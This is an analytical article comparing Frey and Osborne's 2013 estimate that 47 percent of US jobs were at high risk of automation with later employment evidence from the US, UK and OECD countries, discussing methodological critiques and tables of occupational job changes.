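# Frey and Osborne's automation forecast: how it compares with what happened to jobs

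## What Frey and Osborne forecast in 2013 and how it can be checked

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at the University of Oxford. Their working paper, which a journal published in 2017, became one of the most cited studies of technology and work. Researchers in Germany, Japan, South Africa and elsewhere applied its scores to jobs in their own countries, and according to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England adopted its method. The first decade is over and the second has about seven years left, so any verdict on the forecast is still interim.

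Economists before 2013 mostly expected computers to automate routine work, which follows explicit rules that a programmer can turn into code. Frey and Osborne thought this category had become too narrow. Machine learning lets a computer derive a procedure from examples, without being given the rules, and they expected it and mobile robots to extend automation to non-routine work such as truck driving and legal writing. They thought three kinds of ability, which they called bottlenecks, would still hold automation back: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

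### How they arrived at 47 percent

The new technologies had barely reached workplaces in 2013, so Frey and Osborne had no record of past automation to build a forecast on and started from judgement. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They picked these 70 because they felt most confident about them. In *Behind the headline number*, a close examination of the method, the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) count 37 occupations with a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers and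 loan officers. The other 33 include surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET measures to represent the bottlenecks. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts. For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Each measure is a number. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is rated low and open-heart surgery is rated high.

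Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases how to label new ones, to link the nine measures to the 70 labels. They chose a Gaussian process classifier, which gives every occupation a hidden value *f* that is similar for occupations with similar measures. It converts *f* into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so that *f* = 0 gives 0.5 and large positive values give probabilities close to 1. In ordinary logistic regression, *f* is a weighted sum of the measures. A Gaussian process can allow for more complicated relationships, such as a measure that matters only when another is high. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and comparing its predictions for the other half with their own labels. Its average score was 0.894, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared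 with 0.827 for logistic regression.

The classifier then gave each of the 702 occupations in Frey and Osborne's data a probability of automation, which they called the "probability of computerisation". They split the occupations into three bands at 0.3 and 0.7 and added up the 2010 employment in each. High-risk occupations, those at 0.7 or more, made up 47 percent of employment, or roughly 65 million of about 138 million jobs.

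An automation probability of 0.9 means that an occupation closely resembles the ones that the Oxford group considered fully automatable. It does not mean that 90 percent of the jobs will disappear. The calculation includes no date, and the group labelled occupations according to what the equipment of the time could do. Frey and Osborne added "perhaps a decade or two" when they interpreted the result.

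### What they said they were forecasting

Frey and Osborne cautioned in some passages that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" and did not forecast how the mix of occupations would change. They noted that employers may not buy the machines where labour is cheap, and that regulators or the public may resist automation. They also left out cases in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees the worker for others.

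Elsewhere, Frey and Osborne seem to go beyond engineering and predict what would happen to jobs. They wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and that the probability scale could be seen as "a rough timeline". They described two waves of automation with a plateau in between, and expected the first to replace most transport and logistics workers, the bulk of office and administrative support workers, and production workers.

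Frey and Osborne's later remarks do not settle whether the paper was a prediction. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They called it an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were to new technology, not of how quickly those jobs would be automated, and compared it to a guess made in 1900, when agriculture employed over 40 percent of the workforce. That share is now below 2 percent, but the fall took a century. Seven years after the paper came out, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though he still distinguished jobs at risk from jobs that will disappear. Critics have tended to ignore that distinction. *Oops* (2022), a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), presents the 47 percent as the share of US jobs that technology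 would probably eliminate over 20 years, which is a much stronger claim than Frey and Osborne made.

### Three tests

The forecast could pass one of the following tests and fail another.

One test is whether employment in high-risk occupations fell. Many readers took the 47 percent figure to mean that it would, and the paper's phrase "relatively soon" partly supports that reading. This is a harsh test of the paper, because employment in an occupation also depends on population, trade and what customers want to buy, and an occupation can grow while machines take over part of its work. A fall would not prove much by itself either, since jobs also disappear for other reasons.

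*Did high-risk occupations grow more slowly than others?* Comparing occupations with one another removes much of the effect of events that move them all, such as a recession. Frey and Osborne said they were not forecasting this either, but it follows from their rough timeline if technology has much effect on employment. Coelli and Borland require only that the scores explain some of the growth, not that they predict it strongly. They also applied a stricter test to US employment from 2013 to 2018, checking whether the scores explain any growth that the older division between routine and non-routine work does not. The stricter test seems fair, since Frey and Osborne called the existing frameworks inadequate for the new technologies.

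Frey and Osborne stand by their claim that technology would become able to do the work of the occupations they scored highly, but this claim is the hardest to check. In the mathematics of the 2013 paper, an occupation's true status can be judged "only once an occupation is computerised, at some indeterminate point in ...". A high score can therefore be confirmed but never quite refuted, however long the wait. The standard for success is also loose. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, and the classifier reversed the label. Osborne and Frey wrote that the classifier "was proven right" in 2016, when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. One chain shows that a restaurant can run that way, but it is thin evidence that machines can do everything waiters do, which is what a label of 1 required.

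### Faults that carry over into the tests

The 0.7 cut-off for high risk is arbitrary, since nothing in the method favours it over other values, and the share of jobs at high risk depends heavily on it. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, that share is 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7, 31 percent with 0.9 and 17 percent with 0.95. Occupations that score between 0.6 and 0.7 alone hold more than a tenth of employment. Comparing job changes across the whole range of scores, instead of counting losses in high-risk occupations, avoids the need for a cut-off.

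The labels are a more serious concern, because every score is derived from them. Coelli and Borland single out accountants and auditors, whom the Oxford group labelled fully automatable even though the O*NET task list for that occupation includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to operations. They also object that the labels assumed enough data would be available. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled fully automatable, 12 rate average or above for "getting information" as a part of the job, so the assumption treated some of the work as already done.

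It is unclear how the group chose its labels. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, complains that Frey and Osborne disclosed little about who the experts were, how they decided or how far they disagreed. Later papers also differ on how many experts there were. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, mentions a small group, while Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, put the number at 70.

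In early 2017, Walsh asked much larger groups to judge the same 70 occupations. On average, 200 artificial intelligence researchers judged 31.1 of them to be at risk within two decades, and 101 robotics researchers judged 29.0 to be, compared with 37 in the original Oxford labels. The median among 473 readers of a news website was also 37. The Oxford count was therefore somewhat higher than the specialists' averages, though both groups of specialists still put more than two-fifths of the occupations at risk.

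Frey and Osborne cited their classifier's accuracy as evidence that their results were robust, but that accuracy measures agreement with their own labels. If the experts made the same kind of mistake throughout, it would appear in both halves of the data, and the classifier would reproduce it. Lippolis gives a hypothetical example in which experts are reluctant to call jobs they know first-hand automatable, and the classifier extends that bias to every occupation with similar measures. A review of the field, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), concludes that verifying the classifications would take more detailed expert input. Some individual scores also look odd, such as the 96 percent for compensation and benefits managers that *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) points out.

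Frey and Osborne inferred their timeline of two waves from the way the scores bunch near 0 and 1, with few in the middle. Coelli and Borland think the bunching is much more likely a by-product of the logistic formula and of labels that split almost evenly between ones and zeros. Osborne and Frey attribute it to the model's confidence, which they consider justified because the model predicted most of the held-out labels correctly. Even if they are right, confidence that an occupation belongs in a category is little evidence of when anyone will automate it.

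Frey and Osborne expected dexterity to protect jobs from automation, but in their 2013 paper average manual dexterity rises from 22 in low-risk occupations to 34 in medium-risk and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found no clear relation between dexterity and the labels assigned by hand to 70 occupations. The positive relation between dexterity and risk appears when the classifier extends those labels to all occupations, probably because manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion. If handling objects is hard for machines, the scores overstate the risk to many manual occupations. In the comparison of growth rates, those occupations will then do better than the scores imply, however fast the technology moves.

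### The 9 percent estimate

Machines usually take over tasks, and seldom whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) started from this point in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* and estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at risk, far below Frey and Osborne's figure. They used a survey run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in which individual workers report what they do. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with the reported tasks and with characteristics of the worker and the firm, then predicted a separate probability for each worker, so two people in the same occupation could face different risks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, an automation probability of 0.98, but only 24 percent of these clerks work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, at 0.92, the share is 4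 percent.

In a 2017 follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage reported that the share of US jobs at risk dropped from 38 to 9 percent once they accounted for differences between workers within an occupation.

Osborne and Frey replied that the 9 percent model relied on traits that should not be in it, such as sex, education and income. Under that model, they said, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is at less risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' work differs enough from one driver to the next to explain such a gap, and expected firms to simplify tasks to suit the machines, as farms did for the tractor. In the New Statesman, Frey made a related criticism of the OECD's own 2018 study, which put the US figure at 10 percent. He said the OECD had attributed its lower number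 to variation within occupations without publishing "a single plot or figure" to show it.

On this point the evidence favours Frey and Osborne, though it does not show that their 47 percent figure is right. Coelli and Borland, who are critics of the original paper, conclude that the gap arises mainly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which blurs the differences between occupations within each group. They make this point in a footnote based on their own unpublished analysis, but Arntz and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem. They had only broad occupation codes, so each worker had several possible scores.

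Lorenz and colleagues found that the treatment of expert doubt also contributed to the gap. They asked 35 Austrian experts whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of about 100 common occupations to a significant degree within ten years. Using a model built on yes-or-no labels, from the occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, they estimated that 45 percent of Austrian workers were at high risk. The estimate was 12 percent when they built the model on the average opinion about each occupation instead, and rose only to 20 percent when they gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks. Variation between workers thus changed the estimate by 8 points, compared with 33 for the treatment of expert doubt. The researchers consider the lower figures more plausible because the model built on average opinions fitted better.

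Coarse groups and averaged opinions also pull scores toward the middle, so few reach 0.7. The OECD's 2018 study is consistent with this: its median job had a 48 percent probability of automation, but only 14 percent of jobs across the countries it covered counted as high-risk. The order of occupations depends much less on the method. In the Austrian data, the broad occupational groups kept nearly the same ranking under both models, with clerical workers at the top.

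## US employment in the occupations rated most automatable

In the five years after the forecast, US employment grew by about 7.4 percent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest. These figures come from Coelli and Borland, who compared the automation probabilities of 701 occupations with official employment counts for 2013 and 2018. They weighted each occupation by its size in 2013, so cashiers count far more than dredge operators. The growth contradicts any reading of the 47 percent as a forecast that these jobs would start to disappear in this period. The slower growth in high-risk occupations is uncertain on this simple split at a probability of 0.7. If risk made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15 percent of the time (p = 0.148).

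### What the scores add

Coelli and Borland also used the full range of scores, without a cut-off. The line that best fits their data is:

growth from 2013 to 2018, in percent = 13.01 − 6.59 × automation probability

On this estimate, an occupation with a score of 0.05 grew by about 12.7 percent, and one with a score of 0.95 by about 6.7 percent. Occupations with higher scores tended to grow more slowly, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). But the scores account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, so they are a poor guide to any single occupation. The number of personal care aides, for example, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million, although the occupation was rated high-risk. That increase alone added more than a percentage point to the growth of the high-risk group, which had roughly 65 million jobs.

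Most of the link between the scores and job growth disappears once Coelli and Borland sort the occupations into four categories, by whether the work is routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The regression then compares occupations only with others in the same category, such as higher-scored office jobs with lower-scored ones. The coefficient on the score shrinks from −6.59 to −2.69, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about a third of the time (p = 0.345). The categories alone account for 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the scores raises this to 8.4 percent.

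The scores add little to the occupational categories because the two overlap heavily. Routine cognitive work (office and sales jobs) grew by only about 1 percent, while each of the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 percent. Frey and Osborne's scores put 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment (managers, professionals and technicians). The scores therefore predicted slow growth mainly by picking out clerical and sales work, which economists already expected to do badly. These data show little sign by 2018 of the predicted spread of automation beyond routine work. Routine manual work grew about as fast as professional work, although 61 percent of its employment was at high risk and it includes many of the production and transport jobs in Frey and Osborne's first wave.

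This result is not conclusive. The margin of error around −2.69 runs from about −8 to +3, so the scores may still add something useful. The categories also had an advantage because the regression fitted a separate growth rate to each one after the fact. The older theory would have predicted weak growth in routine manual jobs too, but that did not happen.

A fairer comparison is with the routine task intensity index, which, like Frey and Osborne's method, gives each occupation a single number. With both measures in the regression, the link between growth and the automation probability almost disappears (p = 0.704), while the index does somewhat better (p = 0.125). Starting the comparison in 2010 does not improve the results for the automation probability either. With the four categories in that regression, its coefficient turns slightly positive, but the margin of error is even wider.

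Coelli and Borland also checked whether the scores performed poorly because they rate many dexterous jobs as risky, contrary to Frey and Osborne's own theory. Occupations in the lowest third for perception and manipulation grew about 6 points less than those in the middle third (p = 0.049), as the theory implies. Those in the highest third also grew slightly less than the middle third, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The results give some support to the idea of a dexterity bottleneck and suggest that the theory may have been better than the scores.

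ITIF made a simpler check with data up to the end of 2021 and reported a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss, which it calls negative. A negative correlation would mean that riskier occupations lost fewer jobs, but ITIF concludes that they were slightly more likely to lose them. It presumably means a correlation of −0.26 between risk and employment growth, which would be somewhat stronger than the roughly −0.15 implied by Coelli and Borland's weighted data.

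ITIF gives more prominence to the occupations at the two ends of the ranking. Employment of insurance underwriters, which it names as the occupation at highest risk, grew by 16.4 percent from 2013, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation at lowest risk, fell by 8.9 percent. A correlation this weak allows many such exceptions, so the two examples add little evidence.

### Changes since 2019

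The official classification of occupations changed after 2018, which makes it hard to follow the same occupations across the whole decade. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, therefore compares employment in 2019 and 2024. On average, employment fell by 3 percent in 36 high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in 18 moderate-risk ones (scores between 0.3 and 0.7), and rose by 8 percent in 16 low-risk ones.

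These averages cover only 70 occupations, which Broady and colleagues took from lists of those with the highest and lowest "AI applicability", an exposure score based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They did not choose the occupations to represent the workforce, and cashiers, heavy truck drivers and accountants are missing.

The averages also give every occupation the same weight, regardless of size. Among the high-risk occupations, employment of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of models in 2019 at only 2,700. Without models, the average change in high-risk occupations is about −6 percent, the same as in moderate-risk ones. Prosthodontists, dentists who fit artificial teeth, held about 600 jobs in 2019, and their employment grew by 55 percent. Without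 them, the average gain in low-risk occupations falls from 8 to about 5 percent.

The median change, which is less sensitive to such outliers, was about −3.5 percent in the high-risk group, −7.5 percent in the moderate-risk group and +0.5 percent in the low-risk group. Low-risk occupations still did better than high-risk ones, but not by much. Average wages rose by 26 percent in high-risk occupations, or about 23 percent without models, compared with 22 percent in low-risk ones. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and Broady and colleagues do not attribute any of the changes to automation.

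Newer figures look worse for office workers. In a 2026 analysis of official data up to 2025, the economist Gad Levanon found a sharp fall in clerical employment that shrinking industries do not explain. Adjusted for industry, employment of customer service representatives grew by 3.2 percent a year in 2015–19 but shrank by 4.2 percent a year in 2023–25. Employment of bookkeeping clerks went through a similar reversal. Over the same period, employment growth sped up for engineers, life scientists and lawyers.

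The clerical losses resemble part of Frey and Osborne's first wave, but Levanon did not test their scores, and some details don't match the forecast well. Customer service representatives scored only 0.55, and secretaries went from decline to slight growth. Forklift operators and warehouse labourers, who should also have lost jobs in that wave, held roughly steady after the adjustment. ITIF had cited growth in the number of underwriters against the forecast. That growth has almost stopped, but their numbers are not yet falling. Levanon cautions that white-collar hiring slowed broadly in the same years that generative AI arrived, and that the data can't be used to separate their effects.

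### Steep declines and the official projections

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics worked out how unusual it would be for occupations to shrink as fast as the popular reading of the forecast requires. Handel treats the 47 percent as a forecast that the total number of US jobs would fall by that much over 20 years. An abstract for his later article, *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (2026), similarly describes Frey and Osborne as concluding that AI and robots might eliminate nearly half of all US jobs by 2030. Frey and Osborne disclaimed this reading, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the popular version of the forecast than against their paper.

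A fall of 47 percent over 20 years is about 27 percent per decade, since 0.73 × 0.73 is roughly 0.53. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent shrank by a quarter or more per decade. These occupations held 9 percent of jobs in 1999. Steep declines were even rarer in large occupations. About 80 occupations, including data entry keyers, sewing machine operators and switchboard operators, lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the whole period, a combined loss of 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of the 1999 total. Many of these declines look like late effects of older computing and machinery, with trade and offshoring contributing to some.

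This base rate, however, comes from a period when the mix of occupations changed fairly slowly. The economist David Deming measured the pace of change and found that a slower period began in 1990, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025). The base rate may therefore understate how fast occupations can shrink when technology changes more quickly.

Handel also followed 27 occupations that four well-known works, including Frey and Osborne's, had cited as threatened by AI and robots. This tests the wider literature's examples rather than Frey and Osborne's scores, since the list includes surgeons and lawyers, whom the Oxford group had labelled not automatable. Total employment in the 27 occupations grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent across all occupations. The number of heavy truck drivers grew by 8.9 percent, and the number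 of fast food and counter workers by almost 30 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections of employment in each occupation. Frey and Osborne used its data for 2010 but not its projections, arguing that these assumed normal technological progress and left out possible breakthroughs. The projections were close for the 27 occupations as a group, implying growth of 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with actual growth of 7.5 percent.

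That match came from two large errors that cancelled out. Earlier computing had little effect on ten of the occupations, such as translators and truck drivers. The Bureau projected that employment in them would grow by 8.7 percent, and it grew by 13.9 percent. Older software and the internet had already affected the other 17, such as loan officers and cashiers, where employment grew by 2.7 percent instead of the projected 7.1 percent.

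The errors for some individual occupations were far larger. The Bureau expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11 percent, but it fell by 51 percent. It projected a 3 percent fall in the number of computer programmers, which fell by 41 percent. Bureau researchers attribute the programmers' decline mostly to offshoring. Levanon adds that employers have long been reclassifying programmers as software developers, so some of these jobs were renamed rather than lost.

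In the undated slides *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel also compares the projections directly with Frey and Osborne's forecast, and reports that the projections better predicted how the sizes of the high-, medium- and low-risk groups would change over eight years. This comparison requires reading the scores as a forecast of employment, because Frey and Osborne never gave expected sizes for the groups. Handel also puts the likely decline in high-risk jobs at 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030. If that refers to their share of all jobs, Coelli and Borland's results fit it well. The growth rates they report imply that the high-risk share fell from 48.3 percent in 2013 to about 47.5 percent in 2018.

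The Chicago figures allow a rough midterm check on the Bureau's next set of projections, for 2019 to 2029. Nine occupations have complete figures in both studies:

| Occupation | Automation probability | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 | Projected, 2019–29 | Actual, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11% | −51% | −14% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | +3% | −3% | +1% | −3% |
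| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +3% | +1% | +3% | +28% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | +6% | 0% | 0% | −8% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | +8% | −21% | −3% | +3% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% | +30% | +4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +18% | +32% | −2% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22% | +49% | +20% | −9% |
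| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 0.07 | −6% | −28% | −11% | −6% |

The final column covers only half of the projection period and leaves out the self-employed, whom the projections include, so small differences mean little. The large differences are hard to explain this way. Telemarketing lost more than three times the share of its jobs in five years that the Bureau had projected for ten. The Bureau expected strong growth in the number of translators, partly because it thought globalisation would outweigh machine translation, but the number fell. Its projections were much too low for industrial truck operators and financial advisers. Like Frey and Osborne's scores, the official projections seem a better guide to broad groups than to single occupations.

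Telemarketers come closest to fitting the popular reading of the forecast. They had one of the highest scores, and their employment has fallen at an increasing rate, by about 4 or 5 percent a year in 1999–2009, 7 percent a year in 2008–18 and 13 percent a year in 2019–24. But the Bureau's researchers attribute the losses up to 2018 mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid sales calls. Telemarketing would probably have shrunk a great deal in those years even without advances in machine learning.

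## Employment in the UK and other countries since the forecast

In 2014 Frey and Osborne produced a UK version of the forecast with the consultancy Deloitte. They put 35 percent of UK jobs, and 30 percent of London jobs, "at high risk of disappearing over the next two decades", according to a summary in the Future of Work Hub's *Advances in technology* (2014). This wording is stronger than the 2013 paper's. They used the same method, so the UK figure is presumably lower than the American 47 percent because the UK has a different mix of occupations. In the full report, *Agiletown* (2014), Deloitte expected new jobs to outweigh the losses in London, so growth in total employment does not count against the forecast.

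### The official estimate for England

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, published a much lower estimate in 2019. It put 7.4 percent of jobs in England, about 1.5 million, at high risk of automation in 2017. ONS based its estimate on Frey and Osborne's scores, so the gap between the two figures does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about what machines can do.

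ONS modified the task-based method that produced the 9 percent estimate for the US and applied it to 8,892 people in the UK part of the OECD's skills survey. As in that study, each person started with several possible scores. ONS repeatedly shifted weight toward the scores that best fitted the characteristics of the person's job, until the weights stopped changing. It then used a second model to extend the results to a larger survey that has no questions about tasks. This model predicted each worker's risk from broad occupation group, education, age, sex, working hours and a few other traits.

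The highest probability of automation for any occupation was 72.1 percent, for waiters, and the lowest was 18.1 percent, for doctors, according to a letter from Athow (2020) of ONS to the MP Stephen Timms. ONS set the threshold for high risk at 70 percent, just below the top of that range, so a slightly lower threshold could have produced a much larger share of high-risk jobs.

The ONS also reported that the high-risk share had fallen from 8.1 percent in 2011. It said the reasons were unclear but suggested that some automation, such as supermarket self-checkouts, might already have happened. Part of the fall may come from the model, which includes education among the personal traits it uses to estimate risk. A better-educated workforce would lower the estimate even if the jobs stayed the same. Osborne and Frey's objection to including personal traits in such models applies here too.

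### What happened to UK occupations

Deloitte's *From brawn to brains* (2015) compares the UK scores with changes in employment between 2001 and 2015. The four largest falls and the four largest rises were:

| Occupation | Automation probability | Change in jobs, 2001–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants and other secretaries | 0.85 | −204,000 |
| Typists and related keyboard occupations | 0.99 | −108,000 |
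| Bank and post office clerks | 0.98 | −83,000 |
| Retail cashiers and checkout operators | 0.97 | −72,000 |
| Care workers and home carers | 0.50 | +271,000 |
| Teaching assistants | 0.56 | +235,000 |
| Nurses | 0.01 | +186,000 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.01 | +131,000 |

The scores fit these changes well. Of the ten occupations that lost the most jobs, eight scored above 0.7, and none of the ten that gained the most did. But most of these changes happened before Frey and Osborne published their forecast, and the decline of typing and secretarial work was already familiar by then. Deloitte also credits technology with helping to create nearly 3.5 million higher-skilled jobs, compared with more than 800,000 lower-skilled jobs lost. Its comparison cannot separate the effects of technology from those of public spending or an ageing population, which probably explain much of the growth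 in teaching and nursing.

The ONS found that employment grew between 2011 and 2017 in some of the 20 occupations it rated most automatable. But the number of checkout assistants fell by more than a quarter over the same period, The Independent reported in *Automation threatens 1.5 million UK jobs, says ONS*.

ONS's *annual population survey* gives yearly counts for health and care jobs up to 2021. The number of care workers rose from about 700,000 in 2013 to 763,000 in 2021, but almost all of the growth came in the first year, and their share of employment was 2.4 percent in both 2013 and 2021. That is not surprising for an occupation with a score of 0.50. Between 2013 and 2019, the number of doctors grew by 20 percent and the number of medical secretaries fell by 17 percent, though the margins of error around the two counts of secretaries overlap.

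Comparisons that run past 2020 are less reliable. ONS classified jobs under its 2010 system until 2020 and under a new one from 2021. In the annual population survey, the number of nurses falls from 628,000 in 2020 to 505,500 in 2021, while the number of nursing auxiliaries rises from 374,000 to 442,000. The UK is very unlikely to have lost a fifth of its nurses during a pandemic, so most of this is probably due to how ONS coded jobs. ONS acknowledged a coding error under the new system in *The revision of miscoded occupational data*. Fewer households have also been answering the Labour Force Survey, which supplies much of the data for the annual population survey. ONS has since improved its data collection, but ONS (2026) still warns that estimates are volatile, particularly for mid-2023, for 2024 and for small groups.

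Deloitte and ONS described these patterns, but neither tested statistically whether UK occupations with higher scores grew more slowly after 2013, as Coelli and Borland did for the US. Such a test should be possible because ONS has published a series that converts the newer codes back to the 2010 classification. But the conversion doesn't correct for the weaker survey data.

The most recent evidence concerns generative AI. In *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) found early signs of slower recruitment in some of the capital's most exposed administrative and professional roles. The evidence is inconclusive because the whole labour market was cooling at the same time. Dwan-O'Reilly rated occupations by how many of their tasks generative AI could do, which is a different measure from Frey and Osborne's. On this measure, 46 percent of workers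 in London are exposed, compared with 38 percent in the country as a whole. Frey and Osborne had estimated in 2014 that London was at lower risk than the rest of the UK.

### The 2017 forecast for 2030

Osborne later took part in a study that did try to predict employment. *The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017) forecast which occupations would make up a larger or smaller share of the UK and US workforces by 2030. The forecast took into account ageing, globalisation, urbanisation and other trends as well as automation.

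The researchers held workshops in Boston and London in October 2016, where experts judged whether each of 30 occupations would grow, shrink or stay the same, and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. The researchers picked the first ten occupations at random, and an algorithm picked the other twenty, choosing those whose predictions were least certain given the answers so far. They then trained a Gaussian process, the type of model Frey and Osborne had used, on the experts' individual answers. It used 120 O*NET measures, compared with Frey and Osborne's nine.

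About a tenth of workers were in occupations that the model rated likely to grow as a share of employment, and about a fifth were in occupations it rated likely to shrink. Bakhshi and colleagues said they could not know what would happen to the remaining seven in ten. This discloses more uncertainty than a single headline number would, but it also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

In the UK, the researchers expected education, health care and the wider public sector to make up a larger share of employment, and manufacturing, administrative, secretarial and some sales jobs a smaller one. They also expected food preparation, hospitality and elementary services to grow in importance. Elementary services include shelf fillers, whom the ONS soon afterwards rated among the most automatable workers in England. These judgements are compatible because an automatable occupation can still grow.

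The health care prediction is holding up so far. Combined employment in the 33 health and care occupations in the annual population survey grew by about 8 percent between 2016 and 2019, from 3.11 million to 3.37 million workers, while total employment grew by less than 4 percent. The combined figure reached 3.39 million by 2021, so most of the gain came before the pandemic. Confusion between nurses and auxiliaries affects this figure less than it affects those for individual occupations. However, growth in health care was not an especially bold forecast for an ageing country, and care workers, the largest of these occupations, did not gain share.

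For the US, Bakhshi and colleagues were less confident about health care and expected financial specialists to lose share. Financial specialists include personal financial advisers, whose numbers grew strongly in the Chicago figures, but also much larger occupations such as accountants, so the growth in advisers alone does not refute the prediction.

### Twenty-one countries, 2012 to 2019

The broadest comparison is the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), which covers employment in 21 countries, including the UK and the US. Georgieff and Milanez divided each country's workforce into 38 occupation groups and ranked the groups by the share of their jobs that the OECD considered at high risk in 2012. By 2019, employment had grown by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the other half.

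Countries with more jobs at risk, however, did not have slower employment growth. Slovakia had the largest share of jobs at high risk, 34.6 percent, and its employment grew faster than average. Norway had the smallest share, 6.5 percent, and its employment grew more slowly than average. According to the OECD's policy brief on the study, the result held after adjusting for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market institutions. In an online summary, the OECD makes the stronger claim that employment grew faster in the countries at higher risk.

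The two findings can both be true because the first compares occupations and the second compares whole countries. Suppose that risky occupations grow by 6 percent and the others by 18 percent everywhere, and that a country has a share *s* of its jobs in the risky ones:

total growth, in percent = 6*s* + 18(1 − *s*)

Employment would then grow by 10.8 percent in a country with 60 percent of its jobs in risky occupations, and by 13.2 percent in one with 40 percent. The gap is only 2.4 percentage points, while actual growth ranged from 3.3 percent in Finland to 23.5 percent in Ireland. With only 21 countries, differences in migration, recovery from the financial crisis and other factors could easily hide an effect this small. The OECD suggests that automation may also have offset the effect by raising productivity. The country result is good evidence against mass unemployment by 2019, but weak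 evidence that automation had no effect on total employment.

### Is this a test of Frey and Osborne?

The OECD's risk scores come from its 2018 study, which built on the expert assessment that Frey and Osborne organised in 2013 and looked for the same bottlenecks to automation, so the scores are not independent of the Oxford forecast. The main difference is that the OECD estimated risk from workers' own reports of their tasks, while Frey and Osborne used O*NET's descriptions of occupations.

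The comparison therefore partly tests the Oxford group's judgement about which kinds of work machines could do. It does not test the 702 published scores, let alone the 47 percent estimate.

The OECD calls its estimates good predictors of employment growth, which seems generous. In its ranking, managers, professionals and technicians make up 15 of the 19 groups in the less risky half and none of the 19 in the riskier half. Graduate jobs had been growing faster than others for decades, so ranking by education might have produced much the same gap. The averages also count every group equally, regardless of size. Overall growth is 12 percent on this basis, but 8.4 percent when groups are weighted by size.

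There were also large exceptions. Food preparation assistants were the riskiest group, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet they had the second-fastest growth of all 38 groups, behind computing professionals. Drivers ranked sixth for risk, and their numbers also grew, though by less than average. Employment in a residual group of "other clerical support workers" fell by 13.5 percent, the steepest fall of any group, while employment of general and keyboard clerks grew slightly faster than average. The OECD describes the six groups that shrank as all being at high risk in 2012, but sales workers, one of the six, are just inside the less risky half of its own ranking.

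### Job tenure and less-educated workers

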